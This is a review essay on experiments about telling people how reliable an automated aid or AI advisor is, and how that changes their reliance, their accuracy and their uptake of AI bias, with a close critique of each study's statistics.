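Earlier experiments on telling people an aid's reliability had mixed results. Du and colleagues thought this might be because the experimenters had disclosed different figures. In one study, people supervising drones made better decisions after learning how often the drones' target recognition was correct overall. In another, people learned only what share of malfunctions the automation would catch, and did no better than people in a previous study who had received no figure. Comparing separate studies gives weak evidence because they differ in other ways too, so Du and colleagues compared the kinds of figure in one experiment.

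The study analysed the results of 60 university students. In each ten-second trial, a student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, while a set of four photographs on another screen sometimes showed a person, who counted as a threat. An automatic detector called out "Danger" if it recognised a threat. The student could trust the detector or switch screens to check the photographs. Switching took half a second each way and left the circle to drift. A perfect trial earned ten points for tracking and five for detection.

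Each student worked through 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one. Fifteen trials in each set contained a threat. One group learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned the detector's predictive values, which are how often an alarm is right and how often silence is right. The third group learned its hit rate, which is the share of threats it caught, and its correct rejection rate, which is the share of threat-free trials on which it stayed silent. The experimenters taught the students what the figures meant, had them work through an example, and kept the figures on screen throughout.

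| Detector and the figures shown | Alarms reported without looking | Silences accepted without looking | Detection accuracy | Total score (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker: right 74% of the time | 32% | 47% | 84% | 10.6 |
| Weaker: alarms 54% right, silences 92% right | 18% | 84% | 86% | 11.0 |
| Weaker: catches 87% of threats, silent on 69% of safe trials | 33% | 38% | 85% | 9.9 |
| Better: right 90% of the time | 58% | 80% | 90% | 12.2 |
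| Better: alarms 78% right, silences 97% right | 48% | 91% | 91% | 12.2 |
| Better: catches 93% of threats, silent on 89% of safe trials | 55% | 60% | 90% | 11.4 |

The kind of figure mattered most when the detector was silent. Students who knew the predictive values were much more likely than the others to accept silence without checking the photographs, which was sensible because silence was nearly always correct. Students given the hit and correct rejection rates kept switching to the photographs and lost points on tracking. Their total scores were significantly lower than those of the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Some of these students may have misread "silent on 69% of safe trials" as meaning that silence was right only 69% of the time.

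The figures had no reliable effect on how often students reported an alarm without looking, which leads to commission errors. The group that knew the weaker detector's alarms were right only 54% of the time did this least, at 18% compared with about 32% in the other groups. With about 20 students in each group, that difference could be chance. The figures also didn't change detection accuracy or how much the students said they trusted the detector.

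Du and colleagues judge the behaviour against an odd ideal, in which people accept silence 97% of the time when silence is right 97% of the time, and report 54% of alarms without looking when 54% are genuine. This repeats the mistake about the 16 bags. Schuler calls the habit probability matching and notes that it often leads to worse detection than a consistent policy.

Under the scoring rules, a sensible policy was probably to look at the photographs when the alarm sounded and otherwise to keep tracking. With the weaker detector, 11 of 24 alarms were false, and a false report earned no detection points. Looking could gain up to 2.3 points per alarm (5 × 11/24), before subtracting any loss from slower reporting and poorer tracking. After a silence, it could gain at most 0.4 points (5 × 2/26). Students who knew the predictive values came closest to this policy, so the experiment supports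 giving people those values more strongly by this standard than by Du and colleagues' own.

All three groups received a reliability figure, so the experiment can't show whether a figure is better than none. The students also learned after every trial whether their detection had been correct, whereas security officers seldom find out what was in a bag they let through. The students could have used this feedback to work out how reliable the detector was, which probably reduced the differences between the groups.

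### A comparison with people who received no figure

A combat identification experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, published in 2009, included people who received no reliability figure. Participants had to tell friendly soldiers from enemies, some with no aid and others with an aid that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always right when it identified a soldier as a friend, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" might be hostile, neutral or friendly. Half the participants with an aid learned how reliable the "unknown" answer was. According to both Du and colleagues and Schuler, they relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not.

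This is the clearest evidence in this section that an accurate figure can improve decisions, and the study's design helps explain why. Only the aid's "unknown" answer could be wrong, and the experimenters gave the figure for that answer. A soldier given a single percentage for the whole device would have to work out how it applied to each answer, though only "unknown" needs checking.

Schuler also compared people who were told how likely a threat detector was to be right with people who had to learn this by using it. Both groups used the feedback after each trial to adjust how often they checked, but the informed group adjusted slightly faster. When people get plenty of feedback, a stated figure may save them some time at the start and add little afterwards.

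How people respond to a low reliability figure also depends on whether they can check the aid. Schuler describes a 2014 study in which Manzey and other colleagues varied how often the alarms in a simulated chemical plant were genuine. When half or fewer were genuine and students couldn't check them, many students ignored nearly all the alarms. This was much rarer when they could check. An employer who tells operators that half the alarms are false should therefore give them a way to check each one, or they may start ignoring them.

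### Being told and finding out

People can learn an aid's reliability from a description or from using it. Research on choice calls the difference between the resulting decisions the description-experience gap. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) apply the term to a program that warns about phishing emails in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, an earlier abstract on the same task, describes an experiment that separates the two ways of learning. The experimenters independently varied whether users knew the program's actual reliability and whether they received feedback on their choices. They also varied whether the program erred through false alarms or misses.

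People who are told an aid's error rate might make different decisions from people who learn it through use. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of uses. After 20 uses, about two thirds of people will have encountered no errors (0.98²⁰ = 0.67) and may conclude that it never fails. The other third will have encountered at least one and may conclude that it fails at least 5% of the time. Stating the true rate avoids this problem.

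People's experience of an aid is also incomplete for reasons other than chance. Someone who obeys a false alarm and never learns it was false will count it as a success. Without feedback, the people who check the aid least will therefore rate it most highly.

Seeing an aid fail once can protect people from later wrong advice when a general statement that it is imperfect does not. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues told all the students that the aid was not perfect. They gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The early failure also lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92%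 among students who had not seen the aid fail.

### When the stated figure is false

Laura Barg-Walkow and Wendy Rogers's *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* tested how people respond when an aid's stated reliability differs from the reliability they experience. Participants matched bar codes while dispatching trucks from a simulated warehouse, and an aid that was right 75% of the time advised them on the trucks. The experimenters told some people it was 60% reliable, others 75% and the rest 90%. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

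At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as the experimenters had told them. After the first day, the estimates of people told 90% no longer differed from the aid's true reliability, but people told 60% kept underrating it until the end of both experiments. Even so, Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences in how much the groups used the aid, and use generally stayed the same or rose with practice in every group.

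A false statement changed what people thought of the aid for days but had little effect on what they did. Testing a notice by asking users how far they trust the product can therefore be misleading. The result is also mildly reassuring about exaggerated advertising, at least for an aid that is wrong one time in four, because users will soon run into its errors. They would take far longer to discover that an aid advertised as perfect is wrong once in 500 uses.

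The low figure's effect may have lasted because people were already inclined to underrate the aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate imperfect aids, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error too much weight. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underrated their aid too. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports that people rely more on more reliable aids, but by less than the improvement justifies.

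If users tend to underrate an aid, an accurate reliability figure will often be higher than their own estimate. In an experiment that Du and colleagues summarise, Mary Dzindolet and others had people look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 slides with the help of an aid. The half who then learned how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who did not. An employer who discloses an error rate to make staff more careful may therefore lead them to check less. If the aid is good, less checking could improve the average decision while making staff less likely to catch the aid's mistakes.

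## Revealing that an AI advisor is good or poor

Telling people how reliable an aid is should help most when the aid is worse than they think, because they may be better off without it. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with AI advisors that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They told only some participants how good their advisor was.

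### Finding the one honest contestant

The 545 American participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person and four judges questioned them. The real person had to answer truthfully, but the other two could lie. A blind guess would be right a third of the time.

Each participant guessed who was real in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses next to their own and chose which to submit, with a $3 bonus if a randomly chosen final guess was right. About half of them knew only that an AI had read the same transcripts. The rest also learned its score. Those with the poorest advisor read that the AI had identified the right person in one of the five, a 20% accuracy rate. Few real disclosures are this exact, because the figure described the AI's accuracy on the same transcripts the participants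 were judging.

All three advisors were the same GPT-4-based model, which had guessed right on 56% of 132 transcripts. To make the poor advisor, the experimenters drew four transcripts the model had got wrong and one it had got right. People also found those five transcripts hard, getting only 28% right on their own, compared with 41% and 37% for the other two sets. This difference in difficulty makes any comparison between advisors harder to interpret, but the comparison between informed and uninformed participants is sound because both groups read the same transcripts.

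| Advisor's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Right before seeing the AI's guess | Switched to the AI's guess | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Each of the two groups with the poor advisor gave 455 answers. The uninformed group started with 137 right, switched answers 98 times and finished with 116 right. The informed group started with 116 right, switched 62 times and finished with 114.

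The paper's abstract says detection rates "recovered" once people knew the AI's true quality, but nobody lost accuracy and then regained it. The two groups were different people, and both finished at about 25%. The informed group did better only relative to its own starting point, which happened to be 4.6 points lower than the other group's before either had heard of an AI. Comparing the same people's guesses before and after is still a reasonable way to measure the effect. However, a group that starts with more right answers has more to lose by switching, so luck may explain part of the gap. The paper also reports a gain of 0.4 points for the informed group, although its own averages show a loss of 0.4.

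Disclosure therefore probably protected people's own accuracy by making them switch answers less often, but it didn't make them better than the uninformed group at spotting liars. With the 40% advisor, informed participants did finish with a reliably higher rate than uninformed ones, although neither group's final rate differed reliably from its starting rate.

Participants gained about ten points from the good advisor whether or not they were told its quality. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to participants' expectations. Uninformed participants estimated that about three of the AI's five guesses were right, on average, whichever advisor they had. A stated accuracy of 60% therefore matched what people already believed, while 20% was far lower than they expected.

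Participants who were told the good advisor's accuracy scored 46%, but they would have scored 60% if they had always copied it. They overestimated their own accuracy. Their average confidence in their own guesses was about 60%, although only 36% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes they are as accurate as the AI has no reason to switch to its answer.

### Follow it or ignore it

Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly and an aid answers 80% correctly, and nothing shows which of the aid's answers are wrong. Someone who follows the aid every time will be right 80% of the time. It may seem more prudent to follow it on only 80% of the questions, picked at random, since it is wrong on the rest. But that person will be right 76% of the time:

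0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76

| Share of questions on which the person follows the aid | Right if the aid's accuracy is 80% | Right if the aid's accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half, at random | 70% | 55% |
| 80%, at random | 76% | 52% |
| All | 80% | 50% |

The best policy in the table is always either to accept all of the aid's answers or to accept none. With the better aid, each question that people answer themselves lowers the chance of a right answer from 80% to 60%. If the aid's accuracy is 50%, they should ignore it. The stated accuracy helps people choose between these policies if they also know their own accuracy, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

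To do better than 80%, the person needs some information about individual questions. Say they find a quarter of the questions easy and get 90% of those right, but only 50% of the others, for 60% overall. If the aid is 80% accurate on both kinds, they should trust themselves on the easy quarter and the aid on the rest, which gives 82.5%. People do have some of this information. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an aid was right 87% of the time, and participants agreed with it on 87% of all trials but on only 71% of the trials where it was wrong, which means they agreed about 89% of the time when it was right. Someone who followed the aid at random would have agreed equally often in both cases, so these participants had some ability to tell when it was wrong, though they still accepted most of its wrong recommendations.

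People who use a good aid often do much worse than if they had copied its answers. Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person and gave them a simulated face recognition system that was over 90% accurate. Across five experiments, the system improved people's accuracy, but their final decisions were consistently less accurate than the system's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. Adding explanations of the answers did not improve their accuracy further. The study was small (about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics), but the shortfall from 76% is too large to be due to chance.

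False accuracy figures may lead people to misjudge an AI's answers. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, the experimenters misstated the AI's accuracy. People tended to accept its wrong answers when the stated accuracy was high and dismiss its right answers when the stated accuracy was low, but neither tendency was statistically significant. People who received no figure performed best on average, but this difference was not significant either.

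### Choosing among ten AI systems

People usually have several AI systems to choose from, and a stated error rate can help them choose even if it can't identify a wrong answer. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, based an experiment on "lemons", the economists' word for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They committed to a system before seeing its answer, so they had no advice to check.

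Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group, and the experimenters renewed it after every decision so that nobody could find a good system and keep using it. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones. One group, with nine bad systems in its pool, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which identified every bad one.

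The scores resembled the benchmark results that companies advertise. A system with a score of 90% could still be wrong on 85% of the user's own cases.

| Bad systems out of ten | Bad choices with names only | Bad choices with accuracy scores | Bad choices expected from a random pick among high scorers | Bad choices with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | not tested |
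| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 7.7% |

The percentages are shares of the decisions that people handed over. The accuracy scores changed which AI people used, but not how often they used one. With three bad systems in the pool, participants who saw scores got about 1.2 more of every ten decisions right. With six, they got 0.8 more right. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

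Erlei and colleagues conclude that people became worse at using the scores as bad systems became more common. They put the share of bad choices 15 points too high with six bad systems and 55 points too high with nine. They seem to have compared people's choices with the share of high-scoring bad systems among all ten, when the relevant comparison is with the high scorers alone. Someone with nine bad systems sees four high scores, and three of them belong to bad systems. By that standard, people used the scores about as well as anyone could with six bad systems, and only somewhat less well with nine. The scores themselves had become less informative. (With three bad systems, people did better than the scores should have allowed, for no obvious reason.)

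With nine bad systems, the avoidable mistake was using an AI at all. Even a high-scoring system would have been right only about 34% of the time, while earlier studies suggest that people get 50% to 60% of these tasks right on their own. Participants without full information still delegated about a third of their decisions to an AI.

The group with full information made the opposite mistake. They could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they used an AI for only 57.7% of their decisions. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always used the good system. The group had 30 members, but the loss is close to what the follow-or-ignore arithmetic predicts for someone who is right 60% of the time alone and uses a 90% aid on a little over half of the questions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, liked being in control or still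 distrusted AI, but their experiment could not separate these causes.

Participants also learned little about how common bad systems were, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right. People are better at judging a single advisor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learned the right answers took only a few rounds to adjust how much they relied on a chatbot's advice to match its accuracy.

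### Spending less effort and still overruling the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated overconfidence from distrust in a fact-checking experiment. They showed 1,501 Americans 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia, and asked how likely each was to be true. Each statement came with GPT-4o's estimate of that likelihood. The experimenters had calibrated these estimates, so that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct classification.

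An estimate for each statement is much more informative than one overall figure, because it shows which of the AI's answers are most likely to be wrong. People only partly used these estimates. They classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI's estimate, because gains on some statements offset losses on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and searches helped. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

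People also spent about 40% less time on statements when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. This is sensible, because checking rarely helps when the AI is almost always right, but it is inconsistent with overruling the AI on the same statements. These participants gave their own opinion too much weight after gathering less evidence for it.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on 2,000 other people:

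| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI settles the cases where it is confident, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI settles the cases where it is confident, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% |

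The estimates helped people who had to decide every case themselves. Three levels, which an interface could show as red, yellow and green, worked as well as exact percentages. But the results were best when nobody could overrule a confident AI. Under that rule, showing people the estimates for the remaining cases made no reliable difference.

To find out why people underused the AI, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how people combined its estimates with their own views. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own views would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI's estimates would have added 0.1. Their raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Overconfidence may not be the problem for professionals, because an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists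 discounted the AI but were not overconfident. Hospitals and websites that recruit amateur fact-checkers might therefore need different messages.

### When the aid is better than its user

The accuracy gap between AI aids and their users is growing. In the 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that year, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the same statements when it could search the web. They project that if people responded to Sol's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, showing them every estimate and letting them make every decision would give 83.0% accuracy, which is worse than the AI alone. The best division of work would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements. Of 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers examined, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so the model's true accuracy is probably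 higher.

If an aid is more accurate than its users, a notice that made them generally more suspicious of it would lower their accuracy. Stating the aid's accuracy might not help much either, since people compare the figure with an inflated idea of their own ability. This suggests telling users both the aid's accuracy and their own, for example that the aid gets 80 out of 100 such questions right and that they got 60 right without it. *Adapting to the algorithm* describes similar experiments, in which participants knew an algorithm's accuracy and received feedback on their own. Most of them asked for its help on the harder items and relied on themselves for the easier ones. An employer could measure staff members' own accuracy by having them work through some cases with known answers before they see the aid's answers.

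The arithmetic of following or ignoring an aid assumes that the user can't check its answers. When the user can, the aid's error rate can also show whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always reveals the truth, and a wrong answer takes half an hour to fix. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time, a check prevents an average of six minutes of fixing, so the user should check everything. If it is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents only a minute and a half, less than the check takes, so the user should check nothing. With a reliable estimate for each answer, the user could check only those with less than about a 93% chance of being right. These calculations need error rates from work like the user's own. A company's benchmark score could lead the user to skip necessary checks, as the 90% scores on bad systems did in the delegation experiment.

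## "20% wrong" against "80% correct" in simulated diagnosis

A company can state the same error rate for its aid as "wrong 20% of the time" or "right 80% of the time", but people may respond to the two wordings differently. Psychologists use the term "attribute framing" for describing one feature of something in either positive or negative terms. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a "50% success rate" than a "50% failure rate".

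Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, compared the two wordings among people classifying medical images with a faulty AI. In two further experiments with the same task, they tested a general warning. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

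### A disease diagnosed by colour

Participants imagined that they were doctors looking for a fictitious disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each picture showed a tissue sample of dark pink and light yellow cells. Some participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the rest learned the opposite rule. Either dark or light cells made up 80%, 70% or 60% of the sample, which gave six kinds of sample. Participants first practised on 12 samples, and the experimenters excluded anyone who could not get five of the last six right in two attempts.

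Participants then classified 60 samples, each shown below a label, "positive" or "negative", from a simulated AI. The AI labelled 50 samples correctly, and the ten it got wrong were all of the same kind. In the first experiment, these had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and the AI always labelled them as if they were mostly dark. The experimenters left these samples out of the first ten trials so that participants would not lose trust in the AI at the start.

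Finally, after learning that the AI had been disconnected, participants classified 25 more samples alone. Five were of the kind the AI had always got wrong. Five others had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. The experimenters used these to see whether people leaned the way the AI had.

Following a wrong label was a commission error, and an easy one to avoid. Participants could check the label by looking at which colour was more common in the picture below it, without clicking or switching screens.

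### Does stressing the errors work better?

The first experiment had 175 university students. All read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors classify tissue samples. That was the whole message for 59 of them. Another 64 also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and the remaining 52 read the same sentence with "80%" and "correct" instead. Both figures were rounded, since the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time.

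| Message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similarly close samples where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind after the AI was gone | Average estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% | 27.3% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% | 35.0% |
| No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% | 22.3% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that people were less likely to follow wrong advice when the wording stressed the AI's errors than when it stressed its accuracy. The averages fall in that order, but the experiment doesn't establish a difference between the two wordings. Judging by the published standard deviations and group sizes, the seven-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so "20% wrong" could have produced anything from 19 points fewer errors than "80% correct" to five points more. A dependable test of a gap this small would need about 300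 people in each group.

Vicente and Matute base their argument mainly on comparing each wording with giving no figure. They divided the AI's ten wrong labels into the first five and the last five. On the last five, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, while the "80% correct" group did not. But one effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when they are nearly the same size. Their direct comparison of the two wordings on those five samples showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.997).

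The "80% correct" group's advantage over the uninformed group also missed statistical significance partly because the test corrected for all 36 comparisons among three groups at three stages of the task. If Vicente and Matute had compared only the three groups on those last five samples, the advantage would have been narrowly significant. Both figures probably helped, and the experiment gives little indication of which helped more.

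Even the benefit of having a figure is less certain than the table suggests. Participants made more errors under one of the two colour rules, and when Vicente and Matute adjusted for this, the differences among the three groups while the AI was on were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068). The evidence for differences after the AI was gone was weaker (p = 0.129), although the abstract says that stressing errors made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

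Being told a figure may have helped by keeping people from gradually relying more on the AI. The uninformed group made more errors on the last five wrong labels than on the first five, while the other two groups made about as many on both. This effect would matter in a workplace, where people use an aid for months.

### The best estimates came from the people who followed most

After the task, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed students came closest to the true rate, although they had followed more wrong labels than any other group. Knowing roughly how often the AI erred evidently did not keep them from accepting its errors.

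Their estimate may have been accurate because two mistakes cancelled out. People who checked carefully seem to have overestimated the AI's errors, perhaps because wrong labels are more memorable than right ones. People who accepted a wrong label without noticing would not have counted it as an error, which would have lowered their estimates towards the true rate.

The "80% correct" group's estimate of 35% is odd, since their message implied 20%. Some of them may have misread the question and given the 80% they remembered. If about one in seven did so and the rest answered like the "20% wrong" group, the average would be 35%, with about the spread observed. The "20% wrong" message has the small practical advantage of giving people the number the question asked for.

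Neither wording told people where the AI went wrong. Its overall error rate was 20%, but it misjudged every sample of one kind and none of the other five kinds. A notice that the AI misjudges samples with slightly more light cells than dark ones would have been more useful, but Vicente and Matute did not test one. A real company might not know where its aid fails. If it does, giving users only an overall percentage leaves out the most important thing it could tell them.

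### Earlier experiments on the same two percentages

Earlier researchers who compared the same two figures disagreed about whether the wording matters. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005) in which people searched for a target letter among other letters with the help of an aid. People used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect.

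Kim and Song (2020), in *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion*, gave people a problem to solve with an AI's suggestions. Some participants read a positive description of the AI's performance, some read a negative one, and others read none. People accepted the suggestions more when they had read no description than when they had read either one. They also found the suggestions more reasonable when the message came before their decision than after it.

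In a similar 2023 experiment, Kim and Song asked people to choose items that would help them survive in a desert. According to Vicente and Matute, stating "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate" again lowered trust compared with giving no figure, and the two wordings did not differ in effect. The experiment had only 120 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Vicente and Matute's results look more like Kim and Song's than Lacson's, because people relied on the AI most when they were given no error or accuracy rate, and the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. However, Kim and Song measured how readily people accepted the AI's suggestions, which doesn't show whether those who accepted fewer made better choices. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, following the AI less meant fewer errors.

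Even "80% correct" could make people rely on an AI less, because people who are new to it and have read nothing about its accuracy may not think about errors at all, and the figure implies that one answer in five is wrong. In the experiment with camouflaged soldiers, people rated an aid more favourably after learning how many errors it had made, but they had already used it and seen it fail. So a figure may make people more cautious before they use an aid and less critical afterwards. Nobody has tested this by giving the same figure at both points and counting the wrong answers that people accept.

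### A general warning, tested twice

Vicente and Matute then tried a vaguer message on 198 people from the recruitment website Prolific. Everyone read that recommendations from AI diagnostic systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that "artificial intelligence systems are not infallible" and could be biased and make wrong recommendations. The other half read only the positive statement. This might have led them to rely on the AI a little more than a neutral message would have, which would make the warning's effect look larger.

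This time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. Depending on the colour rule a participant had learned, the AI either called healthy tissue diseased or called diseased tissue healthy. Vicente and Matute wanted to know whether people would accept a false alarm more readily than a missed disease.

| What the AI got wrong | Errors by warned people | Errors by unwarned people |
|---|---|---|
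| Called healthy tissue diseased | 15% | 35% |
| Called diseased tissue healthy | 19% | 24% |
| Both together | 17% | about 30% |

The warning reduced errors overall (p ≈ 0.005). It seems to have helped mainly with false alarms, where errors fell by 20 points, compared with five points for missed disease. People who are already wary of an AI's "healthy" diagnosis may gain less from a warning. But the difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant (p = 0.111), and the type of mistake had no significant effect in the next experiment either.

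In that experiment, Vicente and Matute gave the same messages to 243 new participants and added a group who read the warning but got no help from the AI.

| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similarly close samples where the AI was right | Errors on all 60 samples | Errors on the first kind after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 5% | 6.3% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 3% | 6.5% | 24% |
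| No AI, with warning | 4% | 13% | 3.2% | 6% |

(The figures for all 60 samples are averages of the published error rates for the six kinds.)

While the AI was on, the warned group's error rate was only three percentage points lower than the unwarned group's. The margin of error was about 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from 15 points fewer errors to nine points more. People without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which it was wrong, so most of the warned group's 32% error rate came from mistakes they would not have made alone.

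The two experiments gave the same messages before almost the same task, so their results can reasonably be combined. When each is weighted by its precision, the best estimate is that the warning cut errors by about nine points, with a plausible range of one to 16. This benefit is modest, and warned people still made several times as many of these errors as people without an AI. The students in Skitka's flight simulation also followed most of the wrong directives after a general warning.

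Vicente and Matute acknowledge in their discussion that the warning did not stop people from following wrong labels in the last experiment, and they suggest that more extensive or more noticeable messages may be necessary. But in their summary of that experiment, they write that it "replicated the error-mitigating effect" of the warning, a claim they base on what happened after the AI was gone.

### People already knew that the AI made mistakes

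In the first warning experiment, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's labels, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. In the repeat, the shares were 85% and 81%, and both groups estimated that the AI was wrong about 20% of the time. So most people learned within 15 minutes what the warning would have told them, and many of them still followed wrong labels.

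People varied widely in how often they followed the AI. If everyone in the unwarned group of the repeat had followed each wrong label with the same 35% probability, the standard deviation of their individual error rates would have been about 15 points, but it was 39. Some people must have followed nearly all the wrong labels, while many others followed hardly any. A warning that lowers the average may therefore work by persuading some of the habitual followers to look at the cells, with little effect on people who were already looking.

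People who made these errors seem to have known they were following the AI. In all three experiments, those who made more of them also reported following its advice more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.58. They also found the AI more helpful and trusted medical AI more. A simple explanation is that the online participants received about £1.30 for completing the task, and copying the labels was the quickest way to earn it. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may go along with an AI even on easy tasks to avoid being blamed for overruling it, but that seems unlikely to matter much in an anonymous online study.

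### Errors that continued after the AI was gone

The samples without labels show whether people had learned the AI's mistake. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already found that people did so in the same task without warnings. In one of their experiments, people who worked with the AI misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong, and still misclassified 18% of such samples after the experimenters turned it off. People who had never had the AI misclassified about 6% and 5%, respectively.

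In another of the 2023 experiments, some participants worked with the AI first and then alone, and others did the reverse. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% when they later worked alone. Those who started alone misclassified 7%, then 37% with the AI. Practising alone first did not make them less likely to accept the AI's wrong labels.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people might need time to start paying attention again after relying on the AI's labels, or might have learned its way of classifying. The results of the last of the 2026 experiments fit the second explanation better. Its AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells but right about those with 40%, so it treated both kinds as mostly light. Its labels fit a rule that a sample counts as dark only if about 70% of its cells are dark. Someone who had learned that rule would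 make more errors on the 60% samples and fewer on the 40% ones. After the AI was gone, the groups that had used it made more errors than the unassisted group on the 60% samples (15% and 24%, against 6%) and fewer on the 40% samples (8% and 6%, against 13%), although the second difference could be chance. Inattention alone would have raised errors on both kinds.

A shifted rule would also affect samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In 2023, people who had worked with the AI put 58% of these samples in the category the AI's mistakes favoured, compared with 43% among people who had not. In the 2026 wording experiment, the share was 54% without a figure, 45% after "20% wrong" and 46% after "80% correct". In the first warning experiment, it was 66% without the warning and 59% with it. The differences between messages were not reliable in either experiment.

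There is better evidence that a warning reduces carry-over on the critical samples. In the first warning experiment, after the AI was gone, warned people misclassified about 14% of these samples and unwarned people about 28%. In the repeat, the figures were 15% and 24%, and people who had never had the AI misclassified 6%.

Vicente and Matute took the repeat as evidence that the warning worked, because unwarned people did reliably worse than the unassisted group and warned people did not. But the warned group's error rate was halfway between the other two, nine points from each, so the repeat alone supports calling these people affected as much as it supports calling them protected. Combining it with the first warning experiment gives stronger evidence that the warning helped, with a reduction in carry-over errors of about 12 points and a plausible range of five to 18.

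Oddly, the warning seems to have worked more consistently after the AI was turned off than while it was on. Warned people may have followed the labels on the screen without learning from them how to classify. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two experiments' estimates for the AI phase are imprecise.

Other researchers have found carry-over in different settings. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, both with simpler algorithms and with a widely used image generator. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out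 the model's criteria.

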